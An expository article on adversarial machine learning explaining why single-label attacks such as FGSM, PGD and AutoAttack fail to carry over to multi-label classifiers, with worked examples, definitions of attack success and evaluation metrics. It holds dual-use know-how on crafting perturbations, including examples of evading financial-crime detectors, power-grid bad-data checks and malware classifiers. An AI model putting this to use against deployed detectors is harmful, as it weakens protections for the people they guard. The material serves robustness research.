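# Why single-label adversarial attacks do not carry over to multi-label classifiers

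## Single-label and multi-label classifiers, and the standard attack

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a classifier misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks like the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed the effect in image-recognition networks, according to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

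Most of that literature assumes that every input belongs to exactly one class. A model built on that assumption, called a single-label classifier (or often multi-class in papers), picks one answer from a list of mutually exclusive classes. Many real tasks don't fit this assumption. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a document that covers politics, economics and diplomacy at once. A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each label applies, so its answer may contain one label, several or none. The standard attack relies on there being one true class, so it does not carry over cleanly to multi-label classifiers.

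### From scores to answers

Suppose a network that classifies images into three categories (person, bicycle and car) is given a photograph of a person standing beside a bicycle, with no car. The network's last layer produces a raw score for each category, called the logit, z. In this example, the logits are 2 for person, 1 for bicycle and −1 for car.

A single-label model turns these into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

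p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The result is 0.705 for person, 0.259 for bicycle and 0.035 for car. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 (rounding aside), and the model predicts the most probable class, here person. The training data must also name a single class for the photograph. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one true class y is −log p_y. If the true class is person, the loss is 0.35. If the model had given person a probability of only 0.1, the loss would have been 2.3.

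A multi-label model can apply the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each of the same three logits separately. This gives probabilities of 0.88 for person, 0.73 for bicycle and 0.27 for car, which need not sum to 1. The usual rule, which Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) set out in *JMA* alongside the single-label rule, is to output every label whose probability exceeds 0.5, or equivalently whose logit exceeds zero. Here the model outputs person and bicycle but not car. With three labels, a multi-label model has 2³ = 8 possible outputs, compared with three for a single-label model with three classes.

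The photograph now has two positive labels, person and bicycle, and one negative label, car. The matching loss is binary cross-entropy, which adds up a separate log loss for each label. A positive label contributes −log σ(z) and a negative label contributes −log(1 − σ(z)). The three terms are 0.13, 0.31 and 0.31, for a total of 0.75.

The margin m of a label is its score z if the label is positive and −z if it is negative. With a threshold of 0.5, the decision on either kind of label is right whenever m is above zero. Each term of the binary cross-entropy can be written as log(1 + exp(−m)), which applies to each label the logistic loss that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give for a two-class model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Flipping a label means changing its decision from present to absent or the reverse. If the decision starts out correct, an attacker has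 to push the label's margin below zero to flip it.

| Label | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid | Decision at 0.5 | True status | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 0.705 | 0.88 | present | positive | 2 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0.259 | 0.73 | present | positive | 1 |
| Car | −1 | 0.035 | 0.27 | absent | negative | 1 |

Some multi-label systems use no threshold and instead return the k labels with the highest scores. With k = 2, the example model correctly returns person and bicycle, but on a photograph of a person alone it would still return two labels, one of them wrong. A top-k rule depends only on the order of the scores, while a threshold depends on their values. Adding 3 to all three logits changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the top two labels, but it raises the car's logit to 2, so the thresholded model reports a car.

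### The budget and the objective

An attacker with no limits could swap the photograph for a different one, so attacks have a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they may make to the input. The size of the change is measured by a norm, and Carlini and Wagner list three in common use. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ.

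*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixes ε at 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it uses 4/255 under L∞. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget.

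Within the budget, the standard attack turns training on its head. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss; the attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give the general form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the input, y is its one true class and L is usually the cross-entropy. The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success. For the photograph, the attack raises −log p_person from 0.35 until bicycle or car overtakes person. The attacker's goal is to make the top class wrong, and the attack uses the cross-entropy as a proxy because it has a gradient to follow, while a yes-or-no test of the top class does not.

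### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the photograph through the model, computes the cross-entropy loss for person, and backpropagates to get the derivative of that loss with respect to every pixel value. For softmax and cross-entropy, this gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. In the example the weights are −0.295 on person (its probability minus 1), +0.259 on bicycle and +0.035 on car, so the step tends to lower the person logit and raise the other two. The attacker keeps only the sign of each derivative, so a pixel value with derivative 0.4 goes up by ε and one with derivative −0.002 goes down by the same ε.

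Discarding the sizes of the gradient's components suits an L∞ budget, which limits only the largest change to any pixel. An attacker therefore gains nothing by moving a pixel less than the full ε. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no change within the budget would raise it more than moving each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used this linear picture to explain why such tiny changes work. Suppose the gap between the person and bicycle logits were a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.02. Shifting every value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the gap by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031, or about 1.9. The gap in the example is 1, so the classifier now picks bicycle, though no single pixel has changed visibly. In their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method gave a shallow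 softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. They used a large budget of 0.25, which they justified by noting that the digits are nearly black and white.

Real networks are only roughly linear, and one big step can overshoot. The repeated version takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Π denotes projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. Under L∞, this is clipping. If a pixel value starts at 0.500, ε is 0.031 and the steps move the value to 0.540, projection sets it back to 0.531. Values must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four steps in the same direction bring a pixel to the edge of the budget, and later steps change it only if the gradient changes sign. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), a name that comes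 from minimisation, although the attack uses gradient ascent.

Mądry and colleagues often started PGD from a random point inside the budget, then repeated it from other random points. They tried 100,000 starting points for each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not do much better than PGD. For some years, most papers used PGD with cross-entropy as their attack.

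### Choosing the wrong answer, or the smallest change

A targeted attack prescribes the output. In the single-label case that means naming a wrong class t and lowering the loss on it, so both the label and the sign in the formula change:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

To make the example model answer "car", the attacker lowers −log p_car from its starting value of 3.35 until car outscores both other classes. The repeated version of the attack changes in the same way. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack does the same job as running a targeted attack toward every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input, but it takes less computation and is often less accurate.

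Other attacks look for the smallest change that works instead of fixing a budget in advance. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty on how far the highest other logit exceeds the target's, and searches for a weight just large enough to succeed. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the model as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Researchers later adapted both attacks to multi-label classifiers.

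All the attacks described so far need gradients, so the attacker must have considerable access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. This is a strong assumption, made to test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

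### What evaluators run now

These attacks are now rarely used on their own to test models. The usual measure of a defended model is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

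*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how often this had happened and traced failures of PGD to two causes, its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The loss is sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying the three logits of the example by 100 leaves the model's answer unchanged, but the probability of person rounds to 1, the loss becomes flat and the gradient nearly vanishes. Croce and Hein found that the gradient of one published CIFAR-10 model was zero for almost every pixel value, and that dividing the logits by a constant let PGD work again.

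Their remedies were a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits, called the difference of logits ratio. This loss is the negative of the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, it equals −1/3 both before and after the logits are multiplied by 100. Across 43 defended models, the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size. With cross-entropy, PGD with momentum and its best fixed step size left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. The self-adjusting version lowered this only to 54.00%, and switching that version to the new loss lowered it to 48.53%.

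Croce and Hein built a fixed package called AutoAttack from these tools and two existing attacks: FAB, which searches for minimal changes, and the black-box Square Attack. They ran it on over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test, which researchers could supplement with attacks tailored to a particular defence.

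AutoAttack has since become the default for single-label image models. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around it, is the usual reference for these models, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that papers on defences almost always give accuracy on clean images and accuracy under an attack such as AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that survey scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255.

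Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the default of comparing models at a single ε is arbitrary, since one defence may rank above another at a small budget and below it at a larger one. When they varied the budget under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. They propose plotting robust accuracy against ε, using combinations of minimum-change attacks. At the largest computing allowance, these combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the strongest known result on all 13 held-out models under L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. Like AutoAttack and PGD, these attacks succeed only if the highest-scoring class differs from the one true class.

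## What mutual exclusivity gives the attacker

An attacker who wants to change a single-label model's top class usually raises the cross-entropy on the true class and expects an error to follow. That expectation rests on four premises:

- There is one true class, so there is one probability to push down.
- The classes compete. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the true class loses, the other classes gain.
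- One changed decision is a complete error. The model gives a single answer, and if it is wrong, nothing in the output is right.
- A high enough loss guarantees that error.

The K class probabilities sum to 1, so if the true class's probability p_y is below 1/K, the others average more than 1/K and at least one of them must exceed p_y. The loss is −log p_y, so any loss above log K guarantees that the top class is wrong. That threshold is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for the thousand of ImageNet. An error is also possible at a lower loss, because another class can overtake the true class once p_y drops below one half, where the loss is 0.69. Between 0.69 and log K, the outcome depends on how the other classes divide the remaining probability.

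The attacker can ignore these details and keep raising the loss. A gradient attack may stall before it succeeds, as Croce and Hein found, but once the loss exceeds log K, the classifier's answer is always wrong.

### Where a set of labels breaks the argument

Single-label classifiers use what Tondi and colleagues call one-hot encoding, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. In a multi-label encoding, a photograph of a person beside a bicycle has two 1s, and other photographs may have five or none. An attacker who wants to use the standard loss must choose one of the positive labels to treat as the single true class, and nothing in the problem determines which one.

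Without softmax, the classes no longer compete. Mahmood and Elhamifar note in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* that removing the predicted class of a single-label model automatically puts another in its place, whereas an attack on one label of a multi-label model may change none, some or all of the others.

In a multi-label classifier, flipping one decision makes the output only partly wrong. Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs, has 20 labels, so a model with one flipped decision is still right about the other 19. Whether the attack has succeeded depends on what the attacker wanted and how the evaluator defines success.

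Part of the guarantee still holds if the attacker switches to binary cross-entropy. When every decision is correct, every margin is above zero, so every term of the loss is below log 2. A total above L log 2 (13.9 for 20 labels) therefore proves that at least one decision is wrong. It doesn't prove that more than one is wrong, because a single label with a margin of −14 can produce such a total while the other 19 decisions stay correct. Softmax cross-entropy doesn't provide even this weaker guarantee.

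### Two counterexamples

Suppose a multi-label model gives the photograph logits of 2 for person, 2 for bicycle and −3 for car. Person and bicycle are the positive labels, so all three decisions are right. An attacker applies the standard recipe with person as the true class, so the softmax cross-entropy starts at 0.70.

Now suppose that the attack raises the bicycle logit to 6 and leaves the other two alone. The softmax probability of person drops from 0.498 to 0.018, and the loss rises to 4.02. A three-class model is certain to be wrong when its loss is above 1.10, and a single-label model with these logits would predict "bicycle". The multi-label model still returns person and bicycle, as before. Its binary cross-entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.18 because it now assigns a higher probability to bicycle, which is a correct label.

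Subtracting 4 from every logit produces the opposite failure. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the loss on person stays at 0.70, and an attacker watching it would conclude that nothing had happened. But the two logits that were positive are now −2, so the model returns no labels.

| Logits (person, bicycle, car) | Softmax cross-entropy on person | Binary cross-entropy | Labels returned |
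|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | person, bicycle |
| 2, 6, −3 | 4.02 | 0.18 | person, bicycle |
| −2, −2, −7 | 0.70 | 4.25 | none |

A large rise in the standard loss is therefore neither sufficient for an error on a multi-label model nor necessary for one.

The problem remains if the attacker uses both positive labels, giving person and bicycle a weight of one half each. The softmax loss still rises in the first case, from 0.70 to 2.02, and still doesn't change in the second.

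Other single-label losses have the same weakness because they compare the true class's score with the other classes' scores, not with a fixed threshold. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) analyses the multi-class hinge loss, which is zero only when the true class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1. With a linear last layer, a change δ to that layer's input affects the loss only through the terms (w_j − w_y)ᵀδ, where w_j and w_y are the weights of another class and the true class. If δ lowers all the scores equally, these terms are all zero and the loss does not change. The difference of logits ratio, which Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by rescaling the logits, is a ratio of gaps between logits, so it also stays the same when they all shift equally.

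### What the gradients push on

The counterexamples set the logits by hand, whereas a real attacker can only change pixels and follow a gradient. The gradients lead to the same conclusion. Softmax cross-entropy can be written as −z_y + log Σ_i exp(z_i), and its derivative with respect to logit j is

p_j − y_j

where y_j is 1 for the named class and 0 for the rest. For binary cross-entropy the derivative is

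σ(z_j) − y_j

where y_j is 1 for every positive label. The two formulas look almost the same but give very different instructions at the starting logits:

| Label | Softmax: p_j − y_j | Sigmoid: σ(z_j) − y_j |
|---|---|---|
| Person | −0.502 | −0.119 |
| Bicycle | +0.498 | −0.119 |
| Car | +0.003 | +0.047 |

An attacker who increases the softmax loss pushes the person logit down and the bicycle logit up with almost equal force, so about half of the push strengthens the correct bicycle decision. The attack may still flip the person decision, since it lowers that logit. However, the loss can rise just as well through the bicycle logit, and the attacker cannot control which happens.

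The entries of the softmax gradient also always sum to zero, because the probabilities and the target each sum to 1. The loss therefore has zero slope in the direction that shifts all the logits equally, which is the direction of the second counterexample. The loss also changes little in nearby directions. For example, lowering just the person and bicycle logits from 2 to −0.1 removes both labels but raises the softmax loss only from 0.70 to 0.72, while the binary cross-entropy rises from 0.30 to 1.54.

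The sigmoid entries are always negative for positive labels and positive for negative ones, so following the gradient to increase the loss pushes every label toward flipping. Each sigmoid entry depends only on its own logit, whereas raising the bicycle logit would change all three entries in the softmax column.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) met this problem outside image recognition, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. They attack networks used to detect suspicious patterns in payments between accounts. In one test, each account has 11 yes-or-no labels, such as whether it belongs to a cycle of three payments. The losses used in earlier attacks on graphs assumed mutually exclusive classes, so the team wrote a new one, the average of σ(m) over all accounts and labels, which their attack minimizes. This loss is steepest at a margin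 of zero and nearly flat for confident decisions, right or wrong, so the attack concentrates on the labels closest to flipping.

### Is a multi-label model only L binary classifiers?

A good objection is that all four premises hold for each label separately. "Present" and "absent" are two mutually exclusive classes. Their probabilities sum to 1, exactly one of them is true, and a loss above log 2 on that label guarantees a wrong decision. Mahmood and Elhamifar themselves write the multi-label model as a collection of binary classifiers, one for each label. An attacker could therefore apparently succeed by running the ordinary attack L times, once for each label.

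Song and colleagues accept the objection for models built with binary relevance, an older approach that trains a separate classifier for each label. They left these models out of their experiments, reasoning that the models split into uncorrelated parts that traditional attacks can easily defeat.

The objection holds for an attacker who wants to flip any single label, since that attacker can pick a vulnerable label, treat it as a two-class problem and ignore the rest. The objection fails when the attacker cares about more than one label. Attacking each of the L labels separately would produce L different altered photographs, but the attacker needs a single photograph that has the intended effect on every label. This is true even if the classifiers share no weights and were trained separately, so the dismissal of binary relevance goes too far.

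A small example shows that the combined problem can be impossible even when each separate one is easy. Take two unconnected linear models that read the same four pixel values. If δ₁ to δ₄ are the changes to the pixels, the logits are

person: 2 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄

bicycle: 2 + δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ − δ₄

and the budget allows each pixel to change by at most 0.6. Lowering all four pixels by 0.6 takes the person logit to −0.4 and removes that label, while the bicycle logit stays at 2. Lowering the first two and raising the last two removes bicycle and leaves person at 2. But no change within the budget removes both. The average of the two logits is 2 + δ₁ + δ₂, which can't go below 0.8, so at least one of the labels always survives. Adding the two separate attacks together and clipping the result to the budget moves the first two pixels by −0.6 and leaves the last two alone, since the attacks cancel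 there. Both logits end at 0.8, and the combined attack flips nothing.

Experiments on real networks give some evidence of the same difficulty. Song and colleagues adapted DeepFool to multi-label models by writing one linear constraint for each label that had to change or stay the same. On Pascal VOC 2007, they used it to try to flip one positive and one negative label in each of 1,000 photographs while keeping the other 18. It missed 71% of the flips, and its perturbations were the largest of any method they tried. They attribute this to the difficulty of meeting many linear constraints with one perturbation.

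These demands can't fully explain DeepFool's failure, because the paper's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack had to meet the same ones and missed only 5% of the flips, with changes less than a quarter as large. The adapted DeepFool solves its constraints greedily and may not converge, so its solver is probably responsible for much of the failure. An attacker who wants to flip two labels out of 20 can usually find a single perturbation that works by handling all the constraints together.

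Attacks on individual labels are harder to combine when they are prepared in advance. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, study universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to almost any image. They found that adding together patterns learned separately for each label did not produce successful attacks. Learning a pattern for every combination of labels is impractical, since even 25 labels have more than 53,000 combinations of five. Mahmood and Elhamifar instead trained each label's pattern to keep working when other patterns were added to it. An attacker who treats each image separately has an easier task, because they can recompute the gradient for all the labels after every step.

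### What carries over

Researchers in this area often write that single-label attacks cannot be applied directly to multi-label models. *LESSON* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons: the number of positive labels is uncertain, the labels do not exclude one another, and some of them are correlated. Most of the standard attack can still be reused, however, because it consists of tools for searching near an input, which do not depend on how many labels are true.

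Backpropagation works for any differentiable loss, so the gradient methods need little more than a new loss and a new target. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, compare eight adapted single-label attacks, and their version of PGD differs from the original mainly in its target. In the notation used earlier, with α for the step size, it is

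xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(y*, f(xᵗ))))

Here f(x) is the model's vector of scores, and y* has one entry per label, +1 if the attacker wants the label present and −1 if the attacker wants it absent. The minus sign is the same as in any targeted attack, and the random starting point and the projection Π are the same as before. The other adapted methods include one that builds up momentum across steps and one that changes only a small part of the image at each step. Mahmood and Elhamifar likewise base their attack on individual images on AutoPGD, Croce and Hein's self-adjusting version of PGD.

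Repeated steps seem to matter even more than in the single-label case. In the test with two requested flips, Song and colleagues' adapted fast gradient sign method missed 90% of them. Liu and colleagues, who tried to make models report as many labels as possible, also found that iterative attacks did much better than one-step attacks on two models and four image collections.

The minimum-change attacks also keep their general form. In the multi-label version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the penalty is a sum over labels, and each label contributes only while its score is on the wrong side of the threshold.

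A perturbation budget limits only changes to the input, so it needs no alteration for multi-label classifiers. It can take quite different forms. Heijmans and colleagues measure theirs in payments redirected to another account. Their attack gives every payment a probability of being redirected, adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, and projects them after each step so that the expected number of redirected payments stays within the budget. It then samples payment networks from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging one. On the task with 11 labels, the attack redirected 10% of payments and cut the undefended model's average detection score, the area under its precision–recall curve, from 99% to 80%. Heijmans and colleagues also attacked a model that sorts payments into licit and illicit, which are mutually exclusive. For that attack, they could use an existing loss with the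 same search method.

Tian and colleagues attack detectors that report where in a power grid someone has falsified the meter readings. The false readings must obey the grid's physics, so they alter the estimated state of the grid and calculate the readings from it. This keeps the readings consistent with one another and gets them past the grid's usual check for bad data. All four versions of the attack succeeded every time on a simulated grid with 118 nodes, and the hardest version succeeded more than 60% of the time on two smaller grids.

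Black-box attacks also carry over once researchers rewrite their goals. In *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapted eight such attacks, three that use the model's scores and five that use only its final labels. The adapted attacks worked for every kind of goal tested except flipping all the labels at once. When the goal was to hide every label, most of the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on one model and more than 30% on another.

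Attacks that see only the final labels start with an altered image that already has the desired effect, then move it closer to the original, checking after each step that the effect remains. In a single-label problem, any image that the model assigns to the desired class can be the starting point. A multi-label attacker who wants to hide the bicycle and keep the person needs a starting image that produces exactly that set of labels. In *MLA-CoE*, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) create one by running an object detector on the photograph and blurring only the region of the object to be hidden. An evolutionary search then shrinks the change, one group of pixels at a time. With its best setting, the attack hid a single label in 81% of Pascal VOC 2007 images and 91% of Pascal VOC 2012 images on one of the two models they tested.

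In text, attackers usually replace words instead of adding small numbers to pixels. A typical method ranks the words by their importance to the prediction and replaces them one by one until the most probable label changes. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* that this stopping rule no longer makes sense when a text can have several labels. If a model labels a sentence with joy, surprise and love, the most probable label may change while all three stay in the output. They still replace words, but aim for as little overlap as possible between the old and new sets of labels.

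Wang and colleagues restore mutual exclusivity with a substitute model. They send 50 texts to the target model, group the texts and the returned labels into clusters, and train the substitute to assign each text to exactly one cluster, which may be as broad as "positive emotion". They then use an ordinary single-label attack on the substitute to push a text toward the cluster furthest from its meaning, hoping that the target model's detailed labels will change as well. With one query to the target model per text, this succeeded on more than 29% of texts by a measure they designed for multi-label outputs.

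## What counts as an adversarial example when the truth is a set

A classifier that must pick one of 20 exclusive classes can be wrong in 19 ways. If any combination of the 20 classes can be present, as in Pascal VOC, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible outputs. All but one are wrong, though to very different degrees. Of the wrong outputs, 20 have one incorrect label, 184,756 have ten, and one has all 20 labels incorrect.

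Researchers disagree about which of these outputs make an input adversarial. To compare their definitions, suppose the photograph of the person and the bicycle also shows a dog, and the model uses the 20 Pascal VOC labels. Three labels are positive, 17 are negative, and the model gets all 20 right before the attack.

### From one wrong label to all of them

Song and colleagues give the broadest definition. They define an untargeted adversarial example as an input that is close to the original, has the same true labels, and makes the model wrong about at least one label, so any of the 1,048,575 wrong outputs qualifies.

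An adversarial change must leave the true labels the same, which is harder to guarantee for a set of labels than for a single class because every object must stay recognisable. The label-only attack by Chen and colleagues starts by blurring the object it must hide. If the blur turns a bicycle into a smear, a model that reports no bicycle may well be right. Chen and colleagues count the final image as a success only if the L2 norm of the whole change is below 38.8, which for their 448-by-448 images allows a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value. The same limit also allows a change of 0.2 per value concentrated in one sixteenth of the image, which might be enough to make a small object unrecognisable.

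Stricter definitions ask for particular kinds of error. For the example photograph, they can be ordered by the outputs they accept:

| Requirement | Outputs that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least one label wrong | 1,048,575 |
| At least one positive label lost | 917,504 |
| Every positive label lost | 131,072 |
| Every label wrong | 1 |

An output that meets any of these requirements also meets those above it. The two middle rows are equivalent when an image has only one positive label, which is common. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 1.43 positive labels per image for Pascal VOC 2012, so if every image has at least one, at least 57% have exactly one.

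The middle rows have counterparts for models that return the k highest-scoring labels. Qaraei and Babbar (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, study models that tag texts with a few of many thousands of labels. Their untargeted attack succeeds when at least one correctly predicted positive label drops out of the top k. Hu and colleagues want every true label out. If Y is the set of true labels, f_j is the score of label j and f_[k+1] is the (k+1)-th highest score, their condition is

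max_{j∈Y} f_j(x + δ) ≤ f_[k+1](x + δ)

However, Hu and colleagues measure success by a weaker standard than this aim. They count a prediction as correct if it contains all the true labels or consists only of true labels, and count any other prediction as a success for the attack. With k = 3, replacing dog with bus is enough, even though person and bicycle are still in the top three. Their algorithm also stops searching at that point. A 100% success rate by this standard therefore doesn't show that the attack removed all the true labels from the top k.

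Qaraei and Babbar's condition is weaker still, since an attack can meet it by replacing one true label with another. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, designed an attack that does this. It pushes a chosen true label out of the top k and raises other true labels to take its place, so that the usual scores change little. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labels, the attack removed "person" from the top ten in every test image. Precision at 10, the share of the top ten labels that are true, fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for Hu and colleagues' method adapted to the same task. The test made the attack easier to hide, because every image had at least 11 true labels, enough to fill the top ten without "person". According to *DeepSetNet* (2016), only a handful of COCO images have more than ten.

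Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, replace the yes-or-no test with the largest number of labels that any perturbation within the budget can make wrong for a given input. Computing this number exactly is NP-hard. A count of 1 matches the first row of the table and a count of 20 matches the last, but the counts in between don't fit into the table's order, because three wrong labels may mean that the model misses the person, the bicycle and the dog, or that it still reports all three and adds a bus, a car and a sheep.

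Liu and colleagues' attack tries to make a model report as many labels as possible. They turn that count into a yes-or-no test by checking whether it meets a quota. For a collection with 20 labels and an average of 1.4 positive labels per image, their formula gives quotas of 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and 20. True labels count toward a quota as well as false ones, so the example photograph meets the quotas of 2 and 3 before it is altered.

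### Labels to change, keep and ignore

In a single-label targeted attack the attacker chooses one wrong class, but in Song and colleagues' multi-label version the attacker divides the labels into three groups, A, B and C. The attacker wants to change the decisions on labels in A and keep those on labels in B, and is indifferent to C. A targeted adversarial example is close to the original, has the same true labels, and makes every decision in A wrong and every decision in B right. A must contain at least one label, but B and C may be empty. The attacker does not need to specify new values for the labels in A, because each label has only two possible values.

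Yang and colleagues give an example of why an attacker would care about B. Stalkerware is software for spying on someone through their phone. Stalkerware developers may want a malware classifier to miss the label for recording calls but keep the less alarming label for GPS tracking, so that the app passes as a parental-control tool.

Each group can contain both positive and negative labels, which gives six cells. Suppose the attacker wants the example photograph to show a bus and no person, needs the bicycle to stay and no car to appear, and doesn't care about anything else:

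| | A: change | B: keep | C: indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | person | bicycle | dog |
| Negative | bus | car | the other 15 labels |

The attack succeeds if the output includes bus and bicycle and leaves out person and car. The 16 labels in C can take any values, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 outputs qualify. Moving a label from C to A or B halves that number. If the attacker specifies every label, C is empty and only one output qualifies.

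Prescribing the exact output is the narrowest demand an attacker can make, but it has no fixed place in the order above. An output that adds "bus" and leaves the other 19 decisions unchanged meets only the first requirement in the earlier table, while an output that flips all 20 decisions meets all of them. No prescribed output is a stronger demand than another, because a single output can't match both.

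Two attacks with the same description can differ greatly in strictness. An attacker who wants to hide the person has 524,288 successful outputs if the other 19 labels are in C, but only one if they are in B. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) describes both versions and warns that the first may change many labels outside the target set. Qaraei and Babbar's targeted attacks are of the first kind. Their positive-targeted attacks must push chosen true labels out of the top k, and their negative-targeted attacks must bring chosen false labels into it, with no condition on the remaining labels.

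Song and colleagues' experiments are all of the second kind. Besides the test with one positive and one negative flip, they tried flipping all 20 labels, removing "person" and adding "sheep". In every case the labels outside A were in B, so they never tested the indifference that their definition allows. Chen and colleagues also require the whole output to match a target. When they hide one randomly chosen label, the other 19 decisions must match the target too.

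The choice of target also affects how hard the attack is. In one test on Pascal VOC 2012, Tondi and colleagues drew target label sets at random from the training data. Most of these sets contain one or very few labels, and the attacks had to change only 2.18 labels on average. In a harder test, they flipped randomly chosen entries of the true label set, which can produce combinations that appear in no training photograph.

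### One output, several verdicts

Qaraei and Babbar note that an altered input can be adversarial for some labels and not for others. When they replaced the word "executives" with "companies" in an encyclopaedia article on Gregg shorthand, the label "shorthand" fell from fifth place to seventh, but the true labels "language", "writing" and "wikipedia" stayed in the top five.

The two standard ways of combining the decisions on all the labels are exact match and Hamming loss. *Ca-MCF* (2026) defines them, for N inputs and L labels, as

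exact match = (1/N) Σ_i 1[h(x_i) = Y_i]

Hamming loss = (1/(N·L)) Σ_i |h(x_i) Δ Y_i|

Here h(x_i) is the set of labels the model returns, Y_i is the true set, and Δ gives the labels that are in only one of the two sets. Exact match counts a prediction as correct only when all L decisions are right, which is why *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) calls it a non-forgiving criterion. Hamming loss is the share of decisions that are wrong.

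Suppose an attack on the example photograph makes the model return bicycle, dog and bus. By exact match, the model has failed completely. Its Hamming loss is 2/20, or 0.10, so it is still right about 90% of the labels. An attacker who wanted to remove every positive label has failed, because two of the three remain, while the attacker who wanted a bus and no person has succeeded. Two other outputs get different verdicts:

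| Labels returned | Exact match | Hamming loss | All positives lost | Bus and bicycle, no person or car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle, dog, bus | no | 0.10 | no | yes |
| none | no | 0.15 | yes | no |
| person, bicycle, dog and five false labels | no | 0.25 | no | no |

Exact match gives all three outputs the same score. Hamming loss ranks the last one worst, even though it includes everything in the photograph. It also rates a model that predicts no labels as 85% correct.

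The problem is larger on real collections because most labels are negative. Pascal VOC 2012 images have an average of 1.43 positive labels out of 20, so an attack that made a classifier predict no labels for any image would produce a Hamming loss of only about 0.07. Song and colleagues' model had a loss of 0.049 on that collection without any attack. An evaluator who looked only at Hamming loss could mistake a classifier that no longer detects anything for one that has become slightly less accurate.

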